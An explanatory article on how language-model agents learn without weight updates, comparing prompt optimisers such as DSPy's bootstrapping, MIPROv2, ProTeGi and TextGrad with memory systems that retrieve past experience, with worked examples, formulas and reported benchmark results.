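# How language-model agents learn through prompts and memory: prompt optimisation compared with retrieval of past experience

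## Background: changing what a model reads instead of its weights

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes what text is likely to follow. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on its context, which is everything the model reads when it acts, including instructions, examples, descriptions of the tools it may use, and the task itself. Developers who want better results from a trained model can retrain the weights or change the context instead. Prompt optimisation and the retrieval of past experience both change the context. A prompt optimiser proposes new instructions, scores them on examples and keeps the better ones. A memory system stores past attempts at tasks, or lessons drawn from them, and adds the relevant ones to the context when a new task arrives.

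Much of the recent work on prompt optimisation and retrieval of past experience concerns agents. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. At each turn, the model reads its context and specifies an action, such as a database query or a call to a booking service. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task or reaches a step limit. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) set this limit at 20 model calls for a database question and 100 for a simulated science experiment.

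A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the agent's reasoning, its actions, the responses to those actions and the outcome. A rollout is one run of the agent on one task, including the scoring. Researchers usually measure the resources an improvement method uses by counting rollouts, because each one can take dozens of model calls. The harness is everything around the model that a person or a program can edit while the weights stay fixed: the prompt, the memory, skill files and the control code that runs the agent's loop.

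### Context engineering

Deciding what goes into the context, by hand or automatically, is now called "context engineering". The prompt engineer Riley Goodside used the term in early 2023, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*. It became popular in June 2025. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) credits a blog post by the company Cognition with introducing the term to mean doing automatically, in a changing system, what prompt engineers had done by hand for a chatbot. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, endorsed the term online. The software developer Willison (2025) predicted that it would last, since most people had come to think of "prompt engineering" as a pretentious name for typing into a chatbot.

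Karpathy's list of what the work involves was already long: task descriptions, worked examples, retrieved documents, tools, state, history, and the compacting of all this when it grows too large. Chase (2025), in *The rise of "context engineering"*, put the weight on building systems that supply the right information and tools in the right format. A more formal version came a month later from Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, who reviewed over 1,400 papers. They write the context as

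C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where the parts are instructions, outside knowledge, tool definitions, memory from earlier interactions, the current state of the user or the world, and the request, and A is the function that assembles them. Context engineering is then an optimisation problem: over a whole distribution of tasks, find the functions for selecting, retrieving and assembling that give the highest expected score, while keeping C within the length the model can read. Older prompt engineering, in their account, treated C as one fixed string.

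Apart from the length limit, recall is a reason to be selective about what goes into the context. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, which it calls "context rot", and advises developers to look for the smallest set of useful text that gets the result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *Agentic Context Engineering*, saying that models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what matters themselves. Designers of prompt optimisers and memory systems have to decide how much text to give the model, because both kinds of system produce text that can accumulate.

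### Why developers leave the weights alone

An agent in daily use may learn something in one session that it needs in the next, but Chen and colleagues point out that retraining a large model after every session would be prohibitively expensive. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new examples, is cheaper, but they cite evidence that fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions erodes a model's general abilities. An edit to the context takes effect as soon as the next session starts. Because the edit is text, a developer can read, correct or delete it, and Zhang and colleagues add that several models can share it.

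Some developers can change only what a model reads, because sellers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and don't always offer fine-tuning. OpenAI is withdrawing most of its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job on its self-serve platform have been unable to start one, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to create new jobs either. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers the reason was that prompt-based approaches are "now cheaper and faster". This is weak evidence about costs in general, because OpenAI was explaining its own product decision. Sawers also notes that Google still offers managed fine-tuning, as does Anthropic through Amazon's cloud,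 and that anyone can fine-tune an open model.

Fine-tuning also has advantages over prompting. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide, it lets a model learn from more examples than fit in a context, shortens the prompt, and can make a smaller, cheaper model good enough for a particular job. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), agents adapted through their weights needed 62.6% fewer input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on writing tasks than agents adapted through their context, and 88.3% fewer on data visualisation. The context-adapted agents also wrote longer responses than unadapted ones, by 20.1% on writing and 6.1% on data visualisation. A developer pays for training once but pays for a long context at every call, so fine-tuning becomes more economical as the number of calls rises.

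Studies disagree on whether changing what a model reads or changing its weights gives better accuracy. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) cites one result in which prompt optimisation beat reinforcement learning (training that adjusts the weights towards actions that earned high scores) on fixed data. It also cites an online comparison, on an adversarial instruction-following task, in which weight updates beat learning in context. A third project alternated between editing the harness and fine-tuning, and found that whether the harness or the weights limited the agent depended on the domain. Nobody has shown that either approach is better in general, and the two can be combined.

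### The update that both families share

Chen and colleagues write the learning of an agent with fixed weights as a single rule:

c(t+1) = f(c(t), H(t))

Here c(t) is the editable context after t tasks, including any memory kept outside the prompt, and H(t) is the experience so far, a list of tasks with the trajectory and score of each. The updating procedure f uses both to produce a new context, usually with the help of further model calls. The weights do not appear because they stay fixed. They still determine how the agent behaves with a given context, but everything the agent has learned since the start must be stored in c.

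Many methods split f into two steps. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) describes a reflection step, in which a model reads a trajectory, its outcome and the current context, then writes what went wrong and what should change. A second step applies this diagnosis to the context. The paper compares the diagnosis to the gradient in ordinary training, which shows which way to move each weight to reduce the error, but calls the likeness functional and not formal. A gradient is derived from the error by calculus, whereas a written diagnosis may be wrong, vague or contradictory.

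*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) is an especially clear example of replacing weight updates with text. The original algorithm, GRPO, has a model answer the same question several times, compares the scores within the group and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. The training-free version also generates a group of answers, but it has the model compare them in words and adds the resulting lesson to a store of written experience that the model reads on later questions.

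The two families differ in where f writes and in which later tasks use the result. A prompt optimiser edits text that the model reads in full on every later task. A memory system adds items to a store, and on each later task the model reads only the items that a search retrieves. Chen and colleagues gave each family its own slot in one system prompt. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, rewrote the instructions in one slot. ReasoningBank, a memory system, left those instructions unchanged and placed retrieved items in the other.

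### One mistake, two repairs

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at an Italian restaurant on Friday at seven. The booking tool requires a party size, which the user has not given. The agent enters two as the party size and gets a confirmation, but the user is bringing four friends.

A prompt optimiser would give this trajectory and its low score, perhaps along with several other failures, to a model to reflect on. The model might conclude that the agent invents details it lacks, and propose a new line in the prompt telling the agent to ask when a required detail is missing. The optimiser then tries the new prompt on other examples and keeps the line if the scores go up. From then on, the agent reads the line on every task. It can help when a user requests a flight without giving a date, even though the failure that produced the rule didn't involve a flight. But the rule also applies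 to requests that already contain everything the agent needs, and if it is clumsily worded, the agent may start asking unnecessary questions.

A memory system would store the episode, or a short lesson drawn from it, under the text of the original request. The general instructions stay the same. When someone later asks for a table at a Greek restaurant on Sunday, the system finds the stored episode and adds it to the context, which can prompt the agent to ask how many people are coming. A request to convert a spreadsheet will probably not retrieve this memory, provided the store holds something closer. The request for a flight with no date may not retrieve it either, and then the agent makes the same mistake in a new setting.

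Agents often make this mistake. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of whether agents call tools correctly, includes requests with missing details. Chen and colleagues ran an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on such requests before it had learned anything. It called tools speculatively in 91% to 93% of episodes and asked the user for the missing detail in only 3.8% to 5.8%. A companion set of tasks supplies every detail and penalises unnecessary questions, so an agent cannot do well on both by always asking.

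### Finding similar texts

The memory system in the example needs some way to tell that a Greek restaurant on Sunday resembles an Italian one on Friday. Most systems use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system computes a vector for each item when it stores it, and another for each new request. It then compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

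cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For a made-up example with two numbers per vector, suppose the stored restaurant request is (0.8, 0.6), a stored spreadsheet request is (1, 0), and the new restaurant request is (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the cosine is just the top line. It is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 between the new request and the old restaurant request, and 0.6 between the new request and the spreadsheet request, so the system fetches the restaurant episode.

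Real vectors are longer. Chen and colleagues used vectors of 768 numbers, and their figures give an idea of how well the method separates dissimilar tasks. For requests from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the cosine with the nearest other ScienceWorld request averaged 0.95, while the cosine with the nearest database question was between 0.57 and 0.59.

Their version of ReasoningBank retrieved the single nearest item and set no minimum cosine similarity, so it returned an item even when nothing in the store was relevant. A minimum would help, but a high cosine similarity is evidence of similar wording and subject matter, and the lesson may still not apply. For example, "Book a table for four on Friday" is very close to the request that went wrong, so it would retrieve a reminder to ask for a number the user has just given.

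### Where the score comes from

The update rule needs scores, and the most dependable ones come from known answers, where a person has worked out beforehand what the agent should do and a program compares the agent's attempt with that answer. The environment can also supply a score, for instance when code runs or crashes. If neither is available, the model can judge its own attempt. In the booking example, whether the agent learns anything depends on the source of the score. The restaurant's system accepted a party of two, so a score from that environment alone would record a success. A model judging its own trajectory would read the same confirmation and might also record a success. Only a known answer ("ask first") or a complaint from the user would expose the error.

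Experiments also differ in how the agent meets its tasks, and the three common arrangements support different conclusions.

In offline adaptation, as Zhang and colleagues call it, researchers divide a fixed collection of tasks into three parts. The optimiser runs rollouts on the training part and learns from the failures, then uses the validation part to choose between candidate prompts. The researchers hold back the test part until the end because validation scores depend partly on luck. Among twenty equally good prompts, the top scorer will look better than it is. The score usually comes from known answers or from a program that checks the final result. Since the test tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks, a high test score is not evidence that the prompt will work on other kinds of request. Offline adaptation also doesn't measure learning during use, because the context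 stops changing before the test begins.

In some methods, an agent that fails a task tries it again with something new in its context. In Reflexion, an early example, the addition is the agent's own written critique of its earlier attempt. The agent needs a signal that it failed in order to retry, and this score comes from the environment or from the model's own judgement. Success on the third attempt does not show that the agent would do better on any other task, and it may not show that the critique helped. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time by chance will solve it at least once in three independent attempts 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), so a fair experiment needs a comparison with retries that include no critique.

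In what Zhang and colleagues call online adaptation, the agent meets each task in a stream only once. It attempts the task with its current context, the researchers record the result, and the context changes only afterwards. This comes closest to ordinary use, where users seldom offer a second try. The score may come from a known answer revealed after the attempt, from the environment, or from the model's own judgement when nothing else is available. Researchers usually report an average over the whole stream, which mixes early tasks, when the agent had learned almost nothing, with late ones, and which can depend on the order of the tasks. If they shuffle the tasks first, as Zhang and colleagues did, the average also doesn't show what happens when the kind of task changes over time. And because no task is repeated, results from a plain stream can't show whether the agent can still do what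 it learned at the start. To check this, Chen and colleagues froze the context after every 50 tasks and tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, including kinds the agent had not yet met, with eight rollouts for each.

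## Fixed sets of examples: DSPy and the search for instructions and demonstrations

Prompt optimisation on a fixed set of examples began as a search for better wording. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) showed a model five pairs of inputs and outputs from a task, such as singular nouns and their plurals, and asked it to infer the instruction. Their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), collected about 50 candidate instructions, ran them on training examples and kept the one that scored highest. To save computation, it scored all the candidates on a small batch first and tested only those that did well on more examples. On 24 short language tasks, the selected instructions matched or beat instructions written by people. Average accuracy, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, was 81.0% for the selected instructions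 and 74.9% for the human-written ones.

APE didn't normally show its proposer how earlier candidates had scored. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) added these scores in OPRO, the method they introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. At each step, the model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with three sample problems. It then writes eight new instructions, and the cycle repeats up to 200 times. They tested OPRO on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, using about 260 training problems. With Google's PaLM 2-L answering the questions, the best instruction was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set. The best-known handwritten phrase, "Let's think step by step", scored 71.8%.

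Small changes of wording had large, unpredictable effects. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%. APE had found an instruction beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which raised an older OpenAI model's GSM8K score from 40.7% with the handwritten phrase to 43.0%. On PaLM 2-L, Yang and colleagues measured 58.8% for the same instruction, 13 points below the handwritten phrase. A prompt optimised for one model may therefore work poorly on another.

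APE and OPRO are now mainly of historical interest. Vassilyev and colleagues point out that APE's only signal was a score, with no explanation of why one candidate did better than another. They also argue that early searches mostly looked for wording to bring out abilities the models already had, because those models followed instructions unreliably. Both methods also tuned one instruction for one model call, whereas an agent or a search system makes several calls that depend on each other.

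### Declaring a program and compiling its prompts

DSPy, an open-source framework that began at Stanford, was built for programs that call a language model several times. In the paper *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) compare writing prompts by hand to setting a neural network's weights by hand. In the framework, the developer declares each step's inputs and outputs and leaves the prompt text to an optimiser.

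The declaration, or signature, can be as short as `question -> answer`. The developer then picks a module, which determines how the model carries out the step. The simplest module prompts the model for the answer directly, another has it reason first, and a third runs an agent loop with tools. Ordinary Python code connects the modules. For example, to answer a question that needs facts from two Wikipedia articles, a developer can use one module to turn the question and any text found so far into a search query, and another to answer from the retrieved passages. The program calls the first module twice and the second once.

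The developer also supplies a set of training examples and a metric, a function that scores the program's output. For factual questions, the metric might check whether the answer exactly matches the known one. DSPy then "compiles" the program by running an optimiser that fills in every module's prompt to raise the score. The examples usually need labels only for the final answer, not for intermediate steps such as search queries, so a developer who rearranges the steps can compile again with the same data.

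### Bootstrapping demonstrations

A demonstration is a worked example placed in the prompt. Without labels for the intermediate steps, DSPy has to get demonstrations of good search queries from the program's own runs, a process its developers call bootstrapping.

DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* of optimisers collects demonstrations from successful runs of the program. The optimiser makes a copy of the program, called the teacher, and puts some labelled examples in its prompts. It then runs the teacher on one training example at a time, first removing that example from the prompts so that the teacher can't copy the answer. If the final output passes the metric, the optimiser saves each module's input and output as a demonstration for that module. Otherwise, it discards the run or tries again with fresh random sampling. By default, each module gets up to four of these demonstrations, and labelled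 examples without intermediate steps fill the remaining places, up to a total of 16.

In the two-article program, a run that ends in the right answer yields two demonstrations of writing a query and one of answering from passages. But the metric checks only the answer. A run can pass with two useless queries if the model could answer without the passages, and those queries then go into the prompt as examples to imitate. The procedure also favours problems the program can already solve, though a developer can get demonstrations of harder ones by using a stronger model as the teacher. When the metric is a model's judgement and varies from run to run, the choice of demonstrations depends partly on chance.

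Some sets of demonstrations work much better than others, so a variant of the optimiser repeats the bootstrapping with the training examples in different orders. It scores 16 candidate programs by default, including one with no demonstrations, and keeps the best.

### Why the optimiser can't try everything

Suppose a program has three steps, and the optimiser has ten candidate instructions and ten candidate sets of demonstrations for each step. Each step can use any of 10 × 10 = 100 prompts, so the program has 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations. Scoring all of them on 300 examples would take 300 million runs, and 900 million model calls if each step makes one call.

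The metric scores the final answer rather than each step, and the steps affect each other, so the optimiser can't choose the best prompt for each step independently. If it could, it would have only 300 prompts to compare. A better search query, for example, may make no difference until the answering step uses the retrieved passages properly. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which choice is responsible for a change in the score. They tried improving one step at a time, and found this much slower than their other methods and no more effective.

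### MIPROv2

Their own optimiser, MIPRO, searches over instructions and demonstrations together. DSPy now includes a second version, MIPROv2, which works in three stages.

The first stage bootstraps several candidate sets of demonstrations for each module, in the way described above.

In the second stage, a model writes candidate instructions. According to DSPy's documentation, this model reads a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code and of the module in question, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations, and a randomly chosen tip, such as "be creative" or "be concise", meant to make the candidates differ. In the original version, a model produced the data summary by reading the training set batch by batch, adding observations until it had no more to add, and then condensing them into two or three sentences.

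The third stage searches for a good combination. In each trial, MIPROv2 chooses one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every module and scores the resulting program on a small random batch, by default 35 validation examples. To guide the next trial, it fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and estimates which choices go with high scores. The surrogate is a tree-structured Parzen estimator. Roughly, it divides the past trials into a better group and a worse group, and favours options that are relatively common in the better group. If the search step's fourth instruction appeared in 3 of the 5 best trials (60%) but only 2 of the other 15 (13%), the estimator would tend to choose it again. The version in MIPRO also accounts for which options do well together, since the best instruction for one module can depend on the other modules' prompts.

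Scores on 35 examples are noisy. A program that is right half the time will typically score about 8 percentage points too high or too low on a batch of this size. So after every five trials, MIPROv2 takes the combination with the best average batch score so far and tests it on the whole validation set. At the end, it returns the program that scored highest on the whole set. In the three-step example, 50 trials would take 1,750 runs on small batches and about 3,000 on full evaluations. This is practical, but the search would have tried at most 50 of the million combinations, which may not have included the best one.

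The surrogate can only choose among existing candidates, so if all ten instructions for a step leave out the same rule, more trials won't add it. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that their optimisers had trouble inferring the rules of a complex task unless a person had written them in the starting prompt. Later optimisers such as TextGrad and GEPA use failures to write new instructions during the search.

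### The original experiments

The 2023 and 2024 experiments used models that are now far out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can achieve. The experiments are still useful for comparing what demonstrations and instructions each contributed.

Khattab and colleagues used 200 training problems and 300 development problems from GSM8K. With GPT-3.5 and a single module that asked only for the answer, two rounds of bootstrapping raised accuracy on the official test set from 25.2% to 61.7%. Much of this gain came from bootstrapped prompts that led the model to write out its reasoning in the answer field. The metric accepted this because it checked only the final number. In a program that asked for reasoning explicitly, bootstrapped demonstrations scored 72.9%, about the same as the 72.4% for demonstrations with human-written reasoning, so the benefit of bootstrapping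 here was that it saved people the work of writing the reasoning.

The largest reported improvement for Meta's much smaller Llama 2 13B, from 9.4% to 46.9%, came from several changes. The better program sampled five lines of reasoning and compared them, and the researchers also merged the answers of several compiled copies. Even without demonstrations, the five-sample program scored 36.7% on the development problems, so most of the gain came from the program's design and the extra computation for each question.

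Another test used an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions from HotPotQA, each of which needs facts from two articles. On 300 development questions, the agent with GPT-3.5 answered 20.3% correctly without demonstrations and 33.0% with demonstrations written by people. One round of bootstrapping gave 31.0%, and with this many questions the difference from 33.0% could easily be chance. A second round gave 39.0%.

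Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran seven tasks to separate the effects of instructions and demonstrations. Llama 3 8B was the model inside the program, and OpenAI models wrote the candidate instructions. The researchers repeated each optimisation five times. The table gives average test scores in percent. The instructions-only column shows MIPRO without demonstrations, and the demonstrations-only column shows bootstrapping with random search.

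| Task | Unoptimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with nested negation (ScoNe) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Two-article questions (HotPotQA) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| Finding evidence for a claim (HoVer) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA with formatting rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Classifying irises | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
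| Classifying irises, misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Predicting heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations alone beat instructions alone on six of the seven tasks, although on the logic puzzles another instruction-only method, adapted from OPRO, reached 76.1%. The exception was the version of HotPotQA with formatting rules that the researchers made up for the test, such as putting people's names in lower case and ending dates with "Peace!". An instruction can state all the rules, including any that a handful of demonstrations might miss. The starting prompt already contained the rules, and the optimiser had to find a wording that the model would follow.

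MIPRO did better on five tasks, by as much as 13 points over demonstrations alone. On the iris task with a correctly spelled prompt, it scored higher than random search on the training examples (98.4% against 95.2%) but lower on the test examples. This looks like overfitting, meaning that MIPRO picked a prompt that suited the particular training examples. However, there were only 75 training examples, and the test gap is about four flowers out of 75.

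All of these results come from one small model. Models that follow instructions more reliably may gain more from a well-written rule and less from a demonstration, so the advantage of demonstrations may not carry over to current agents.

### What DSPy recommends in 2026

DSPy's advice has moved towards optimising instructions. In 2024, its documentation recommended bootstrapping with random search as a rule of thumb for users who didn't know where to start. By June 2026, the introductory guide put GEPA first, and *Where to go next* suggested bootstrapping or MIPROv2 if GEPA didn't suit the task. GEPA changes only the instructions and leaves any demonstrations unchanged.

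The choice between GEPA and MIPROv2 depends on what the metric can return. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, GEPA suits tasks where the metric returns a written account of what went wrong along with the score. It still runs with only a score, but works much less well. MIPROv2 needs only the score, so it remains a reasonable choice for a developer who can tell right answers from wrong ones but can't say much more.

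The choice among the older optimisers depends mainly on the number of examples available. As of March 2026, DSPy's overview of optimisers suggests simple bootstrapping for about ten examples and random search for 50 or more. It recommends MIPROv2 for developers who have at least 200 examples and can run at least 40 trials. More generally, DSPy advises that 30 examples can be useful but that developers should aim for 300. It suggests using 20% of them for training and 80% for validation, the reverse of the usual split for neural networks. A likely reason is that a few good runs supply enough demonstrations, but finding the better of two similar prompts takes many scored examples.

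### What the search uses and what it leaves behind

These optimisers need a fixed set of examples that the developer can score, and they also need many rollouts. In the HotPotQA experiment, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues allowed a budget equivalent to 50 passes over 500 training examples, or 25,000 runs of a program that makes three model calls per run. By DSPy's estimate, a typical simple optimisation run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, while larger ones cost tens of dollars. Optimising an agent can cost far more. At 100 model calls per rollout, the 4,750 rollouts in the three-step example would take 475,000 calls.

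The result is a file of readable text containing the chosen instructions and demonstrations, and every later task gets this same prompt.

KNNFewShot, a member of the bootstrapping family, comes closer to a memory system. It computes an embedding of every training example in advance. When a new input arrives, it retrieves the nearest examples, bootstraps demonstrations from them and then runs the program. Different inputs get different demonstrations, but according to DSPy, every call also requires a small compilation. The collection it searches is also fixed, so the developer has to rebuild it to add new experience.

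When the tasks change, the developer has to notice and repeat most of the work. Suppose the restaurant booking tool from the earlier example starts to require a phone number. Every old demonstration of a restaurant booking now shows a call that the tool will reject. The developer needs new examples, a metric that checks for the phone number, new demonstrations from fresh runs, another search over combinations, and a new test set to measure the result. The search can start from the old prompt, because DSPy's optimisers accept a program that has already been optimised. But if the new examples contain only restaurant bookings, the search may choose a prompt that does worse on flights, and the developer won't see this in the scores. To catch this, the developer has to keep examples of the old tasks in the validation set and pay to run them again in every full evaluation.

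## Fixed sets of examples: TextGrad and written criticism as a gradient

MIPROv2 chooses among instructions written in advance, but some other optimisers generate new ones after each round of failures. One model call uses the failures to generate a criticism of the prompt, and a second edits the prompt to address it. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, called this kind of criticism a "textual gradient", after the gradients used to train neural networks. A year later, TextGrad extended the idea to systems that make several model calls.

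### Criticising and editing a prompt

Pryzant and colleagues' method, ProTeGi, starts from a rough prompt and a set of labelled examples. At each step, it runs the prompt on 64 examples and puts the errors into groups of four. It shows a model the prompt and one group of errors, and asks for four reasons the prompt could have caused them. In separate calls, a model writes an improved prompt for each reason, then rewords each new prompt to produce more candidates.

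In one example, the prompt asked whether a statement was a lie, with "Yes" meaning a lie. The model wrongly answered "No" about a Texas senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers. The criticism was that the prompt ignored "the speaker's potential biases or agenda". The edited prompt mentioned biases, but it also asked for "Yes" if the statement was true. This reversed the labels, so the edit would probably have lowered the score even though the criticism was reasonable.

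ProTeGi therefore has to test its edits. It keeps the four best prompts at each step and considers up to eight new candidates from each. To avoid running all 32 on every example, it repeatedly tests the candidate with the highest value of

Q(p) + c √(log t / N(p))

Here Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score, N(p) is the number of examples it has run on, t counts the rounds of testing and c is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so every candidate gets tested, but most of the tests go to the candidates that are scoring well. With an average of 25 tests per prompt, ProTeGi scored 0.66 out of 1 on lie detection using this rule, compared with 0.59 when it spread the tests evenly.

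Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks. It raised scores by an average of 15.3% over the starting prompts. It also beat an APE-style search, which rewords prompts without criticising them, by 3.9%, and this is the fairer comparison. In a larger repeat with 12 trials per method, its advantage in accuracy was one or two percentage points on three tasks and five points on the fourth, detecting users' attempts to get around a model's rules. Scores on all four tasks peaked after about three steps.

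### Passing criticism back through several calls

Training a neural network starts with a loss, a number that measures the error. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and uses calculus to find how each weight should change to reduce it. *Automatic “Differentiation” via Text* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TextGrad, which does something similar with text.

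In TextGrad, a variable is usually a piece of text, such as a prompt, an answer, a program or a molecule in chemical notation. The variables form a graph, with an arrow from each text to every text that a model or another program produces from it. The loss is an evaluation, which can be a model's written judgement, the output of a program's tests or the result of a simulation. TextGrad passes criticism backwards along the arrows. An optimiser call then rewrites whichever variable the developer wants to improve.

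The preprint's simplest system has two model calls:

Prediction = LLM(Prompt + Question)

Evaluation = LLM(Evaluation instruction + Prediction)

The plus sign joins two texts. To improve the prompt, TextGrad makes three more calls:

∂Evaluation/∂Prediction = ∇LLM(Prediction, Evaluation)

∂Evaluation/∂Prompt = ∇LLM(Prompt, Prediction, ∂Evaluation/∂Prediction)

New prompt = TGD.step(Prompt, ∂Evaluation/∂Prompt)

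In calculus, ∂y/∂x is the rate at which y changes as x changes. Here it stands for written advice on how to change x so that y improves. ∇LLM is a model call that returns this advice, and TGD.step ("textual gradient descent") is a call that rewrites the text to follow it.

In a made-up example, the question is "I have two cabbages, three onions and a chair. How many vegetables do I have?" The evaluation instruction includes the right answer, five.

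| Text | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Answer the question. Think step by step. |
| Prediction | Two plus three plus one is six, so you have six vegetables. |
| Evaluation | This is wrong. The answer is five, because a chair is not a vegetable. |
| ∂Evaluation/∂Prediction | Leave out anything that is not a vegetable before adding. |
| ∂Evaluation/∂Prompt | Tell the model to check each item against the category in the question. |
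| New prompt | Answer the question. List each item with its quantity, leave out items outside the category asked about, and add up the rest. |

When TextGrad requests advice about the prompt, it includes the advice about the prediction in the request. This step takes the place of the chain rule in calculus, which multiplies the effect of the prompt on the prediction by the effect of the prediction on the evaluation. TextGrad can't do this because it has nothing to multiply. In a longer system, it repeats the step backwards through the graph, with at most one extra call per arrow. If a text feeds into several later ones, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them.

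### Improving a single answer

A developer can make the answer itself the variable. TextGrad then criticises and rewrites that one answer several times, and the next task starts from scratch. The loss usually has to work without the right answer, since a developer who already had it wouldn't need to search for it.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried this on LeetCode Hard, a set of difficult programming problems with hidden tests. GPT-4o wrote each program, and TextGrad revised it over five iterations using the results of local tests. Averaged over five runs, 36% of the programs passed every hidden test. Reflexion, an earlier method of retrying with written self-criticism, reached 31% with a worked example in its prompt. The preprint gives the pass rate for GPT-4o's unrevised programs as 23% in one place and 26% in another.

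On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, TextGrad raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51% to 55%. It revised each answer three times and then took a majority vote over all the versions. The baseline was a single answer per question, so some of the improvement may have come from voting rather than from the criticism. The same procedure raised accuracy on college physics questions from 91.2% to 95.1%.

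The researchers also used TextGrad to revise radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer and to design drug-like molecules. To design the molecules, they started from small chemical fragments and ran ten iterations for each of 58 proteins. One program estimated how strongly a molecule would bind to the protein, another estimated how closely it resembled a usable drug, and a model turned the two scores into advice, such as adding groups that form hydrogen bonds. For the 29 proteins with approved drugs, the resulting molecules had binding scores similar to those of the drugs and higher drug-likeness scores. Both scores are computer estimates that TextGrad optimised directly, so they are weak evidence that the molecules would work as medicines.

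### Improving a reusable prompt

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to find a prompt that works across many questions. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and the stronger GPT-4o wrote the criticism. Each of the twelve steps combined criticism from three random training examples, so TextGrad used at most 36 different examples for criticism. After each step, it tested the new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if the score had improved. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with DSPy's bootstrapped demonstrations for comparison.

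| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy, eight demonstrations | TextGrad, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| Sorting words | 76.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 72.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

TextGrad's lead over DSPy in counting objects is about seven questions in a test set of 100. Its prompts were also cheaper to run because they contained no demonstrations. Combining TextGrad's instruction with DSPy's demonstrations gave 82.1% on GSM8K. *Nature* published the TextGrad work in March 2025, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

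The models in these experiments are long out of date, but Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested TextGrad with newer ones in *STEVE*, using GPT-5.4-mini to answer and GPT-5.4 to criticise. Accuracy rose from 18% to 44% on a harder version of object counting, and from 27.5% to 32.0% on a set of data-science programming problems. On a revised version of GSM8K, which left little room for improvement, it rose from 98.0% to 98.2%. Their larger experiment covered ten benchmarks and three critic models, with GPT-3.5 still answering. TextGrad's final prompt scored lower than the starting prompt in 5 of the 30 combinations of benchmark and critic. On a task about geometric shapes, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 33.9% even though the much stronger GPT-5 wrote the criticism.

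A higher score can also hide a new problem that the metric doesn't measure. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) optimised prompts with TextGrad, GEPA and MIPROv2, and checked requirements that the metric left out, such as valid citations. On HotpotQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, while citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Most of this damage occurred because the new prompts led the model to reason before giving its answer in the required format, and a limit of 200 tokens cut off many responses before the answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the loss in the content of the answers was under one point.

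The reusable prompt can also be part of a memory system. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used TextGrad to tune the prompts that extract facts from old conversations and write profiles of the people in them. When the system answered a question badly, TextGrad passed the criticism back to these prompts, because they might have left out a detail the answer needed. Sun and colleagues tuned the prompts on two conversations, then used them unchanged on other conversations and with other models.

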